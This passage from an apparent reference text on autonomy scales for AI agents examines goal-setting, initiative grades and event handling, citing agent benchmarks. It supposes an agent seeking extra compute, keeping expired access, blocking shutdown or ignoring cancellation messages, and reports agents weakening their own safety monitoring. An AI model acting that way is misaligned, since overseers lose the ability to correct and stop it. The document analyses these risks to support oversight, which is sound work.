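In this scenario, ARTUE adds two goals, seeking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship (McKenney and Ruml, 2023, *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*). It forms both in the same way, but sheltering helps with the delivery, because a ship that sinks can't complete it, whereas the rescue only delays it. We therefore can't tell from the fact that a program has "formed a goal" whether it is still working on the old one.

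*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) reports that experts supplied the rules that determine when ARTUE forms a goal and how important the goal is. ARTUE therefore did not decide by itself that storms call for shelter, either. It was closer to following standing instructions than to setting goals independently. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still describes goal formulation as largely domain-specific.

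Aha describes two conditions under which goal reasoning is useful: the human operator is not always available, and nobody can specify in advance the right goal for every situation. An underwater vehicle meets the first condition because it may be out of contact for weeks. The library agent can usually message the manager, so it has much less reason to choose a goal for itself.

Even an agent that can change its goals may not need to. Aha describes a program for simulated air combat that responds to some surprises by looking for another plan to achieve its current goal. If it finds one, it doesn't form a new goal. Software agents should do this too. When version 4.2 turns out to be vulnerable, the agent should look for a different version that is safe before it considers whether removing the library is still the right goal.

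McKenney and Ruml argue that agents don't need a separate component for goal reasoning. In their simulation, a Navy ship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines on a small grid. Its only goal is to keep its total penalty low. Each move adds 1 to the penalty, losing the Navy ship adds 40 and losing a cargo ship adds 80. Before each move, the program generates possible positions for the submarines and plans for each. The ship began to patrol even though nobody had programmed it to. It did better than ships that followed fixed patrol routes, and only a version that could see every submarine did better than it did.

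Patrolling could be a goal in ARTUE but is part of the plan in McKenney and Ruml's program, even though the ship might sail the same course in both. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) uses a single planning method both to form goals and to work out how to achieve them. The structure of the software therefore can't determine what counts as goal-setting. McKenney and Ruml set their ship's goals by choosing the costs. By making a cargo ship worth twice as much as the Navy ship, they decided in advance when the Navy ship should sacrifice itself.

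### Missions, limits and upkeep

Sifakis separates an agent's mission, or overall purpose, from the goals it pursues along the way, which can change while the mission stays the same. Transient goals, such as parking, end once the agent achieves them. Invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, are constraints the agent must respect throughout.

In the manager's request, removing the vulnerable library is a transient goal and not breaking the service is an invariant one. An invariant goal can force the agent to change its plan. *R-HTN* (2026) describes agents that look several actions ahead and repair any plan that would take them into a forbidden zone, so that it avoids the zone and still achieves the user's goal. Changing a plan to respect a limit is planning, but relaxing the limit so that the plan can go ahead is goal-setting, because the limit is part of what the principal asked for.

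Sifakis also wants agents to look after themselves. For example, when a car's battery falls below 15%, the car sets itself the goal of recharging and chooses a charging station. It would keep this goal even if the current trip were cancelled, because it also needs power for the next one. This makes sense for a car whose ongoing job is to carry passengers. But if a software agent has only one assignment, securing a larger computing budget for future work would not serve anything it has been asked to do.

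### Four tests

The four tests below are original to this reference and draw on the theories above. They are not part of any standard, and nobody has measured how consistently different people would apply them.

1. **Would the aim lapse if the principal withdrew the assignment?** A means has no purpose once its end is gone. If the agent would carry on regardless, it is pursuing the aim for some other reason.
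2. **Does the aim need authority that nobody has granted?** Being able to do something is not the same as having permission. An agent's password may open systems that its assignment has nothing to do with.
3. **Would the principal regard the alternatives as equivalent?** If the manager would be equally happy with any of the available options, the agent can choose. If not, choosing one adds something to the assignment.
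4. **Does the aim outlast the assignment?** The new version of the library will obviously stay in place after Friday. The test is whether the agent, or something it has set up, goes on pursuing the aim.

The lapse test and the duration test can give different results. An agent that repairs an unrelated bug on Thursday would have done so even if the manager had cancelled the upgrade, but the repair finishes before the assignment does. An agent that watches the new version for errors for a month would not have started without the upgrade, but it continues long after the job is complete.

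An aim is part of the plan if the agent would drop it were the assignment withdrawn, it needs no further authority, the principal would have no preference between it and the alternatives, and it ends when the job does. An aim that the agent would keep pursuing after the assignment was withdrawn or the job was finished has become a goal of its own, so the agent should drop it or propose it as a separate assignment. An aim that needs more authority, or has alternatives that the principal would rank differently, may still be a means. But choosing it involves a decision that belongs to someone else, so the agent should ask.

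### Four subgoals from the library job

| Subgoal | Would lapse | Within authority | Alternatives equivalent | Ends with the job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find every copy of the library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part of the plan |
| Take the service offline for an hour to install the new version | Yes | No | No | Yes | A means, but the manager should decide |
| Scan all the company's code every week for vulnerable libraries | No | No | No | No | A new goal |
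| Upgrade a framework that the payroll team also uses | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Hard case |

The manager won't care in what order the agent searches for copies of the library or which tools it uses. Taking the service offline is also only a means to the upgrade, but a manager who would accept an hour offline at night might not accept one at noon. The weekly scan would commit the company to work that nobody has approved, so the agent should only suggest it in its report, even if it is a better idea than the original assignment.

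In the hard case, every safe version of the library needs a newer version of a framework, a larger package of code on which the company has built several programs. The payroll software also runs on it. The agent is able to edit the shared code, and the upgrade would remove the vulnerability.

This could reasonably be called ordinary planning, because the manager asked for a result, the upgrade would produce it, and the agent would abandon the upgrade if the manager cancelled the job. But permission to edit shared code may not include permission to change what the payroll team relies on. The agent could instead copy the security fix into a private version of the old library, which would leave payroll alone but give the company some extra code to maintain. The manager and the payroll team would probably each have a preference between these options.

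The framework upgrade is therefore a means that requires someone else's decision, and the manager may not be entitled to make it alone. If nobody replies before Friday, the private copy is the better choice because it affects only the booking service and is easier to reverse.

The change to the sales report in the invoice example is a similar case. The agent made it only to complete the invoice fix, but the report's readers might not have considered the alternatives equivalent. The agent was right to submit the change for review before release, provided that the reviewer knew to check with those readers.

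An assessor can apply three of the tests without guessing at an agent's motives. The assessor can cancel a trial run halfway through and see what the agent still does, compare the agent's actions with the permissions people gave it, and look for scheduled tasks and open accounts after the job ends. The equivalence test is harder because it depends on what the principal wants, which the principal may not have said.

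### When the instruction is vague

A vague instruction leaves out some of the principal's preferences, and the agent has to fill the gaps. If the library agent assumes that "without breaking the service" allows an hour offline, it has decided part of the goal, although the log would show only a step in a plan. The manager might not have a preference until someone asks, and until then the equivalence test has no answer.

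An agent should ask its principal a question if different answers would lead to results the principal would tell apart, rather than asking about everything. For example, a manager who doesn't care which safe version the agent installs will not want to answer questions about it.

*CONTRA* (2026) automates a similar check for coding agents. It takes a possible question, generates programs based on different answers, and compares how they behave. With a limit of five questions, it scored higher than the comparison methods on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary questions. But this comparison of behaviour would miss some differences that matter. In the hard case, both solutions might produce a booking service that behaves identically, while only one affects payroll.

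According to *CONTRA*, methods that let the model decide whether to ask a question often miss necessary ones. Training can help, but asking often is not enough. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to judge when a question is worthwhile and tests them on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked a question first on 85.6% of the vague instructions. It decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, so it must have asked needlessly on more than 16% of the complete instructions. Other methods asked at similar rates but were substantially worse at judging when to ask.

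Some of the tests probably make agents look better at asking questions than they would be at work. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming problems ambiguous, but its instructions tell the agent to ask about ambiguities rather than guess. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives an agent incomplete requirements and a simulated client who can answer questions, and explicitly requires the agent to clarify critical details. Both are useful for measuring how well an agent asks when told to, but the manager who typed one sentence about a library didn't tell the agent to ask.

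*SWE-Clar* does have the advantage of scoring the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the finished software. An agent can guess the requirements correctly and deliver a working program, but a buyer learns little from that about what will happen when the agent guesses wrong.

Powell and colleagues studied how much help an agent needs when it learns to choose goals by asking an expert. They replaced ARTUE's rules with a system that asked the expert questions. In the tests, another program played the expert. Over 30 practice runs of the storm scenario, the agent asked an average of 11.2 questions, 90% of them in the first ten runs. In a submarine hunt, it asked an average of 26.9, spread more evenly. The expert could also criticise the agent's choices after each run. Without any criticism, the agent sometimes failed catastrophically because its questions never corrected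 a wrong assumption it had made early on. An agent can only ask about the gaps it notices, so someone still has to check the assumptions it made without asking.

### Harmless goals and dangerous means

A subgoal may be unsafe to leave to the agent even if it is purely a means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals may still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless someone counteracts them. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a similar idea, instrumental convergence. Some means raise the chance of success for a very wide range of goals, so agents with quite different goals may all have a reason to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) groups many of these means under power-seeking. Self-preservation is one of them,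 because an agent that no longer exists has no power.

The library agent has similar reasons on a smaller scale. More computing power would let it finish the tests sooner, keeping its access after the approval expires would make it easier to fix late problems, and preventing anyone from switching it off before Friday would ensure that a shutdown didn't make it miss the deadline. These aims could all end with the assignment on Friday, but calling them part of the plan would not make them acceptable.

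*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that the larger argument has a gap. Even if power would help agents achieve many different goals, it does not follow that they will pursue it, because they might also care about the consequences. Those who predict catastrophe have to show that agents would find disempowering humanity acceptable. This is a fair criticism of the inference that agents will seek power because it is useful. It is less reassuring to someone who runs a booking service, since an agent that cares about humanity's future could still exceed its permissions in small ways.

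In practice, the authority test is a better safeguard than a prediction about what agents will want. An agent needs someone's permission for extra computing power or extended access, even if they would help it meet the deadline. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The authority test gives the same result whatever the explanation, because an instruction to do a job does not include permission to weaken the safeguards around it.

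The lapse test needs an additional safeguard. An agent determined to remove the library by Friday could reason that a cancellation would stop it, and so avoid reading the manager's messages. In principle its aims would still lapse if the manager withdrew the assignment, but it would never learn of the withdrawal. The manager therefore needs a way to cancel the job that the agent cannot block, such as revoking its access or stopping the program that runs its loop.

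## Deciding whether goal-setting belongs to the agent's core task

J3016 leaves the choice of trip out of the driving task because that choice belongs to the user. Designers of a scale for software agents could treat goal-setting the same way, count it as part of the task, or score it separately.

The choice matters most for agents that start work nobody requested. Suppose one agent upgrades a library when a manager asks, while another scans the company's code every night and starts whichever repairs it ranks highest. They may be equally good at upgrading libraries. They can have the same level on a scale that leaves out goal-setting, but only the nightly agent can reach the top of a scale that includes it. If goal-setting has its own score, the agents differ on that score and match on the other.

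### The case for leaving it out

If choosing the assignment were part of the core task, an agent that waits for assignments could never perform the complete task, even if it needed no help after the request. By the same reasoning, a self-driving taxi would fall below Level 3 because its passenger chooses the destination. Leaving goal-setting out also means that, at every level, people decide what they want done.

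*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for supply chains in which people own the goal at all five levels, and the agent takes on more of the work between the goal and the action at higher levels. At Level 1 the agent carries out tasks, at Level 2 it also forms them, and at Level 3 it also breaks the goal into parts. At Levels 4 and 5 it interprets the goal as well.

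*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one scale for what an agent can do and another for what a company allows it to do. The company assesses the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit, then lowers the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. At the fourth of the five permission levels, people set goals and constraints in advance but do not approve individual steps.

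Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil describe two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could pursue a goal unsupervised, but a person supervises it because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The second answers engineers' questions about oil field operations. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice. In both cases, the company gave the system less authority than it was capable of handling. By the same logic, an agent's ability to choose goals is not a reason to make choosing them its job.

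The division is less clear at the top of this scale. At the fifth allowed level, people set only policies, and the agent makes all decisions within them. If a policy is very broad, the agent chooses nearly every goal.

### A score that cannot tell a plan from a new goal

Trumpler and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy from an agent's records. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself, and the consultation rate is the share for which it had to consult someone:

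Autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The two weights add up to 1, and each organisation chooses them.

Suppose the library agent performs 20 tasks. The manager assigned 4 of them, the agent generated the other 16, and it consulted someone about 2 of the 20. Its initiative rate is 0.8 and its consultation rate is 0.1. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. Now suppose 4 of the agent's 16 tasks were upgrades to other libraries that nobody had mentioned. The score is still 0.85, because the formula counts an unrequested project the same way as a step in the plan.

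Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another. Language models ran the four companies for ten simulated weeks. In each of 240 runs, the researchers varied how much independence one company's instructions encouraged. A 0.1 increase in the score was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and about €7 higher for the retailer. There was no clear relationship between the score and costs for the factory or the wholesaler.

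These results are a good reason not to assume more autonomy is better. They are weak evidence about goal-setting, though, because every company started with the same three goals and could not delete them. The simulated user also approved every request, so asking for help never changed what an agent did.

### The case for counting it

J3016 loses little by leaving out the choice of trip, because a car with no passenger or dispatcher stays parked. Some software agents, however, start work by themselves. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, describes "dots", personal assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and "find ways to help before you ask". A dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match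 policy, and request a refund once the user approves.

In the television example, the dot has done most of its work before the user knows there is a decision to make. A scale that begins when someone sets a goal would leave out the monitoring, the choice of what to pursue and the decision to interrupt the user. Mistakes at this stage can be serious even if the agent does everything afterwards perfectly. For example, an agent could correctly carry out a switch to a cheaper internet plan for a household where someone needs the faster connection for work.

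Dots can also act in many places. OpenAI says they can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. The same update gave more American users a feature that completes purchases in ChatGPT once they approve them.

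*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews agent products and research and concludes that risks to people increase as users cede more control. Actions that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways, and an agent with broad access can delete files or spend money without a person checking each step. If users can also cede the choice of goal, a scale meant to warn people about risk should presumably include that choice.

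Some definitions and scales already include goal-setting. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent partly by its pursuit of "its own agenda". Lassiter and Bent summarise a five-level scale by Morris and colleagues in which people and AI coordinate goals as well as tasks at the third level.

These sources support counting goal-setting as part of the core task less strongly than they first appear to. Franklin and Graesser treat goals that someone else designed into an agent as part of its own agenda, and even a thermostat qualifies as an agent under their definition. The definition excludes programs that run once and stop, such as a payroll program, but it covers both agents that choose their goals and agents that receive them.

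Mitchell and colleagues base their levels on how much of a program's behaviour the language model controls. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code, but it still starts from a user's request. They define proactivity separately, as pursuing a goal that the user did not directly specify. One example is an agent that monitors a refrigerator and buys whatever is running out, without the owner's knowledge. This agent could work with a few fixed tools, which would give it a fairly low level. The agent that fixed the Swiss invoice error is closer to the top because it wrote and ran its own code, although it did nothing until a developer asked. A person worried about unrequested purchases would rank the refrigerator agent higher.

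Counting goal-setting in a single level is a practical problem because it combines how much help an agent needs with whether it waits for a request, and these can vary independently.

### The case for scoring it separately

J3016 pairs a driving level with an operational design domain. An agent's level could similarly come with a grade for goal-setting.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality (the range of tasks an agent can handle) and efficacy (its effect on its surroundings). They adapt the autonomy scale from SAE's levels. The four scores form a profile, which shows differences that a single combined score would hide. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 out of 5 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores 2 for goal complexity because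 it pursues the single goal of winning, while Claude scores 4 because it can coordinate several objectives.

But goal complexity mainly measures how complicated a goal the agent can handle, not who chose it. A Waymo driverless car also scores 4, although its passenger chooses the destination. Only the top grade refers to agents that generate their own goals, and it combines this with interpreting vague goals. An agent that interprets vague requests well but never starts anything on its own has no obvious grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention self-set objectives in their discussion of generality, so a reader has to look for goal-setting under two headings.

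Their autonomy scale also lacks a counterpart to SAE's driving task, because it refers to "the majority of tasks" and "all tasks" without specifying which tasks.

The Functional Intentionality Test (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026), described in Lassiter and Bent's survey, comes closer to separating the two. It gives separate scores for purpose, which is how well a system keeps to a stable goal, and volition, which is how much it does on its own initiative. An agent that started many projects and abandoned most of them could score high on volition and low on purpose. However, the volition score also rises when an agent starts its own multi-step plans, which the library agent has to do to complete an ordinary request.

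A separate grade should therefore cover only how assignments begin. The scale below is original to this reference, and nobody has measured how consistently different people would apply it.

| Initiative grade | How work begins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone requests each assignment | The agent that fixed the Swiss invoice error |
| 1 | The agent looks for work and proposes it, but waits for approval before changing anything | A dot that finds a lower price and waits before requesting a refund |
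| 2 | The agent starts kinds of work that its principal specified in advance | An agent with a standing instruction to install every security update |
| 3 | The agent chooses and starts any work that serves a broad purpose | An agent told to "reduce customer complaints" |

The grade depends on what the agent does before anyone agrees, so the same product can have different grades for different kinds of work. A refrigerator agent has grade 2 if its owner listed the foods to replace, and grade 3 if it decides what the household should eat. An agent that pursues an aim outside the purposes its principal gave it has exceeded its authority, and this does not raise its grade.

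### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its levels by the user's role. As the agent's autonomy increases, the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch the activity logs and switch the agent off.

In the framework's main example, the user makes the same request at every level, asking for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A user in the operator role does most of the research, while a user in the observer role receives a finished report. The user sets the goal in both cases, so the framework fits best with leaving goal-setting out of the agent's core task.

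Feng and colleagues' framework is harder to apply to unrequested work, because it defines the user as whoever issues the initial request. When a dot notices a cheaper television, its owner may have done nothing more than switch the dot on. The dot's behaviour also resembles two of the framework's levels. At the lowest, an agent may suggest actions but must wait for approval to carry them out. At the fourth, an agent does nearly everything alone and asks the user to approve consequential actions. Choosing between them would require deciding how much of the dot's work came before the assignment.

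### When several people could have set the goal

Leaving goal-setting out of the core task works best when someone can name the person who set the goal. The developer who typed the sentence about Swiss invoices clearly set that one. With proactive agents, the goal can have several sources. OpenAI designed dots to look for ways to help and enables them by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. An employer may leave that setting on, and an employee's messages tell the dot what matters to them. If the dot begins reorganising a rota, OpenAI, the employer and the employee have all contributed to the goal, though perhaps none of them asked for a new rota.

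The employer can be treated as the principal, just as a taxi company is the user of its fleet. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but to work with the agent, the employee still needs to know whether it will wait for instructions.

A goal is harder to trace to a person when a system has several agents. Feng and colleagues allow a user to be another AI, so an orchestrator that requests a software upgrade counts as the upgrading agent's user. The user may therefore have set the goal without any person knowing about it. The assessor should trace the request back to a person with the authority to make it. If the request instead started with an agent that chose the assignment, the initiative grade should apply to the whole system, not only to the upgrading agent.

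### When interpreting a goal changes it

Trumpler and colleagues let the agent interpret the goal while a person still owns it. This division is sensible if the person would recognise the interpretation as what they meant, but it is harder to maintain when parts of the goal conflict.

Their own simulation contains such a conflict. The retailer's agent had to minimise its company's costs and maintain a service level of at least 95%, while also helping to keep the whole supply chain stable. The retailer started with 16 units, and new orders took at least four weeks to arrive. Customers wanted 32 units in the first four weeks and 70 over the whole game. Unless some stock was already on its way, at least 16 units had to be late, so even perfect ordering could have filled at most 77% of demand on time. The retailers' average fill rate was 29%.

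The agent could not meet the service target, and its instructions did not rank the three goals. It could order heavily to get as close to 95% as possible, or accept poor service to limit its costs. Under Trumpler and colleagues' framework, this choice would presumably count as interpretation. The owner of a real shop would probably consider it a business decision, and might be alarmed that software had made it.

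Interpreting can therefore be part of the core task, but only if the principal has a chance to correct the result. For example, before making a plan, the library agent could tell the manager that it is treating an hour offline at night as acceptable.

People leave so much unsaid that no one can confirm every interpretation, as defenders of a single scale could point out, but the agent only has to state the assumptions that matter to the principal. Their objection is strongest for very broad purposes. "Reduce customer complaints" could mean fixing bugs, answering emails faster or making the complaints form harder to find. An agent that chooses one of these has done most of the goal-setting.

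### What buyers, regulators and safety assessors need

For a general definition, it is best to leave goal-setting out of the core task and report the initiative grade beside the level. The level then describes how much of an assignment the agent completes, and the grade describes how assignments begin.

A buyer comparing agents for a particular job can usually leave goal-setting out. Someone choosing between two bug-fixing agents wants to know which parts of a repair the staff will still have to do, and both agents will get their assignments from the same list. The initiative grade becomes useful when the product is a general assistant with access to email, passwords or money. An assistant that proposes refunds needs a different amount of attention from its owner than one that requests them without asking first.

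A regulator needs a separate grade for goal-setting. If goal-setting counted towards the level, a company could avoid the rules for the highest level by having a user type one sentence before the agent began. If the scale left goal-setting out, the same rules would apply to an agent that waits for requests and one that looks for its own work. With a separate grade, a regulator could require a named person to be responsible for any agent of grade 2 or above, even if the agent is fairly simple.

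Feng and colleagues propose certificates for an agent's level of autonomy. A developer would submit an agent to an independent body, with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level. The certificate would cover a particular combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. A certificate could also state the agent's highest initiative grade, and adding a tool for making payments would then be a reason to check both the autonomy level and the initiative grade.

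A safety assessor should examine goal-setting, even though it is outside the core task. The harm from a badly chosen goal is as real as the harm from a badly executed one, and Mitchell and colleagues are right that broad access makes both worse.

Ordinary tests can miss what an agent does when it has no assignment. In the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues suggest, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. The assessor then gradually increases the user's help until the agent succeeds often enough, and the amount of help determines the agent's level. This evaluation would not show what the agent does without an assignment, because every task begins with one.

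An assessor can add a run with no assignment. The agent would spend a week connected to a simulated inbox, calendar and bank account. These would contain a few opportunities to be useful, such as a bill with an overcharge, and a few temptations to exceed its authority, such as a colleague's unpaid invoice. The assessor would then record what the agent started, whether it asked first, and whether anyone had given it a purpose that covered the work.

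## Noticing and responding to events during the work

An agent can have a clear goal and a sensible plan and still fail because something changes after it starts. In the library example, a colleague may edit the same file, the publisher may withdraw the version the agent chose, or the agent's permission to release may expire on Thursday night. J3016 includes noticing and responding to events in the driving task, as object and event detection and response (OEDR), and an agent's core task needs an equivalent part.

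### The stages of OEDR

SAE International names the stages of OEDR (detecting, recognising, classifying, preparing a response and carrying it out) without defining each one, but an example from its notes on remote assistance shows why it helps to separate them. A driverless car detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, so it stops. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The car detected the object and responded safely but did not recognise it as a bag, and a sensor that detected bags from further away would not have solved that.

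For the library agent, the stages might look like this when a colleague edits a file:

1. **Detect:** the file no longer matches the copy the agent read on Monday.
2. **Recognise:** the difference is a colleague's edit to the line that sets the library's version.
3. **Classify:** the edit conflicts with the agent's work, because it selects a version that is still vulnerable.
4. **Prepare:** the agent holds back its own edit and finds out why the colleague chose that version.
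5. **Respond:** the agent reconciles the two changes and runs the tests again.

If the colleague had only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, the agent could have stopped after the third stage. An agent that can't classify changes has to react to all of them or to none. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that was listed as validated when an agent read it. The snapshot gets a new version number after a routine audit, which leaves it fit for use, and also after a failed validation, which makes it unfit. An agent that only compares version numbers gets the same warning in both cases, but it can distinguish them by checking whether the snapshot is still valid at the moment of use.

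### Sustained operation

To be assigned a level, a system must perform the driving task on a sustained basis, which J3016 defines as performing it "both between and across external events". The system must keep operating between events and respond when they occur. Adaptive cruise control qualifies because it does both. Conventional cruise control doesn't qualify because it never responds to events, and automatic emergency braking doesn't because it does nothing between them.

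A script that installs the newest version of a library at 2 a.m. every day is like conventional cruise control. It would do so even if the company had announced a release freeze an hour earlier. A program that undoes a release whenever errors rise sharply is more like emergency braking. An agent passes the test if it keeps working through quiet periods and adjusts its work when circumstances change.

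Running in a loop is not enough to pass, because an agent could read everything on Monday and work from its notes until Friday, responding only to its own test results. An agent that fixes its plan in advance to protect against planted instructions also loses some of its ability to respond. Conversely, a script with one extra line that stops it when a website is down does respond to one event.

Asking which events a program responds to is therefore more useful than asking whether it responds at all. SAE accepts limited OEDR at Levels 1 and 2 but expects complete OEDR from Level 3 up. By analogy, a vendor who says an agent performs the whole core task should be able to list the events the agent handles.

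### Six kinds of event

The table below is original to this reference. The experiments later in this section support most of the misses it lists, but the entry for expiring access is only a reasonable guess.

| Event | Sign | Right response | Usual miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed file or record | The contents differ from what the agent read | Check the facts the next step relies on, then continue or replan | Acting on the old value |
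| Failed call | An error, a long silence or an implausible result | Retry if the fault looks temporary; otherwise find another permitted way or report it | Repeating the call, or accepting a wrong result that looks normal |
| Expiring access | An expiry time, and later a refusal | Ask for an extension early, and do the steps that need access first | Treating the refusal as a glitch, or looking for another way in |
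| New message | A reply, comment or notification | Work out who sent it and whether it changes the assignment | Not reading it, or obeying someone without authority |
| Planted instruction | Text in a file, web page or tool result that tells the agent to do something | Treat it as information and report anything suspicious | Taking it for a request from the principal |
| Result of the agent's own action | The state afterwards differs from the intended one | Confirm the effect before relying on it, and repair any damage | Assuming that the action worked because the command ran |

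A new message can change either the assignment or only the plan. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a meeting room. If the user moves the meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the agent should book a room for 16:00. If the room becomes unavailable, the agent should look for another room, because nobody has authorised another time.

The last row of the table has a precedent in section 8.11 of J3016, which extends OEDR to events that the driving system itself causes, such as errors it has not diagnosed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of why agents fail at long tasks, describes two versions of this problem. In a missed transition, something has changed and the agent does not register it. In a false transition, the agent proceeds as if an action had succeeded when it had not. For example, an agent might try to move to a temporary folder,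 fail, and then delete every file in the folder it was still in. The delete command itself would work correctly, so an investigator would have to look at the previous step to find the mistake.

### Checking at intervals

SAE International accepts that drivers sample the road rather than watching it constantly, while they also glance at signs or tune the radio. An agent samples too, since it usually learns about the world only between steps. We can calculate the downside of sampling.

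Suppose an agent checks for events every T minutes. Events start at random times and last m minutes on average, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. If the next check is s minutes away when an event starts, the chance that the event lasts until then is e^(−s/m). Averaging this over every value of s from 0 to T gives:

Chance of catching an event = (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

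For events that last five minutes on average, the results are:

| Minutes between checks | Checks per hour | Events caught |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 10 | 6 | 43% |
| 5 | 12 | 63% |
| 1 | 60 | 91% |

An agent that waits for a 40-minute test run without looking at anything else is in the first row. Checking sixty times an hour instead of six roughly doubles the share of events an agent catches, but uses ten times as much compute. It often takes less compute to have ordinary software record events as they happen. A warning that lasts only five minutes then stays in the log until the agent reads it.

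The formula applies to events that end by themselves, such as a brief outage or a temporary halt to releases. A colleague's edit stays in the file, so the agent will find it at the next check, but the agent may act before then. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. For example, an agent reads a calendar in one step and acts on it in a later one, although someone may have changed it in between. The best protection is to check immediately before acting, however often the agent has checked before.

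### Gaia2 and its successors

In most tests of agents, the simulated world stays still until the agent acts. In Gaia2, a test that researchers at Meta published in *ARE* (2025), time passes and messages can arrive while the model generates a response. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The software shows the agent any waiting notifications before each call to the model, so the time between checks is the length of one step.

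In one scenario, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend Kaida, and has to change the calendar if she replies with another time. In another, it asks the user's colleagues who is ordering a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Froger and colleagues also added irrelevant events, such as spam emails, and random tool failures to test whether these distract the agent.

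The best model overall, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 79.6% of the search tasks and 69.2% of the tasks that required a long series of actions. It completed 40.4% of the tasks where it had to adapt to a change, and none of the tasks with deadlines. In the scenarios with distractions and tool failures, it completed 35.4%, compared with an average of about 48% across the five kinds of undisturbed task. That comparison is rough because the disturbed scenarios came from a smaller selection. The spam and tool failures also occurred together, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to distraction.

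Later models have improved unevenly. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 completed 96.2% of Gaia2's search tasks and 55.0% of its adaptation tasks, but still only 4.4% of those with deadlines. Yang and colleagues also developed a method for turning static tasks into changing ones, and used those tasks to train small models. Training raised one model's completion rate from 3.00% to 70.34% on CostBench, a travel-planning test in which prices and available tools change during the work. The trained models still had difficulty with deadlines and with wrong results that came without an error message.

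### Perception, comprehension and projection

A failure rate doesn't show why an agent missed an event, but aviation psychology offers a way to find out. Mica Endsley, who studied fighter pilots, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *AI Awareness* (2025) recounts how Endsley interrupted simulated air battles to ask pilots about their own position and their enemies. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) points out that each level needs a different kind of test. For example, an agent that never opened a file has a different problem from one that opened it and drew the wrong conclusion.

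**Perception.** In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed a fact after an agent had seen it. The agent had to book a clinic appointment using a mailbox, a calendar and a booking website. After the agent had seen a session's location, the website changed it without announcing the change. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 such tasks. It completed 2 when the confirmation page included a reminder to check the location and a link to the original record, and 15 when the page also showed the new location. The model could evidently deal with the change once it was shown the new location, so it mainly failed to perceive the change.

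The same model did much better in a second task, approving insurance claims. The correct payment was the claim minus a deductible, up to a limit that changed during the work. For example, with a $900 claim and a $100 deductible, lowering the limit from $1,000 to $600 would reduce the correct payment from $800 to $600. Opus 5 looked up the limit again without prompting and got all 10 cases right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, but 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. The samples are small and the two tasks differ in several ways, but an assessor can't assume that an agent that notices changes in one application will notice them in another.

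*BlindToChange* (2026) reports a similar result for changes in the real world. Leading agents nearly always found a recent change when asked about it directly, but often missed it when the request depended on the change without mentioning it. Many never checked whether the fact had changed. A test that mentions the change therefore measures how well an agent can look something up, which is much easier than recognising the need to do so.

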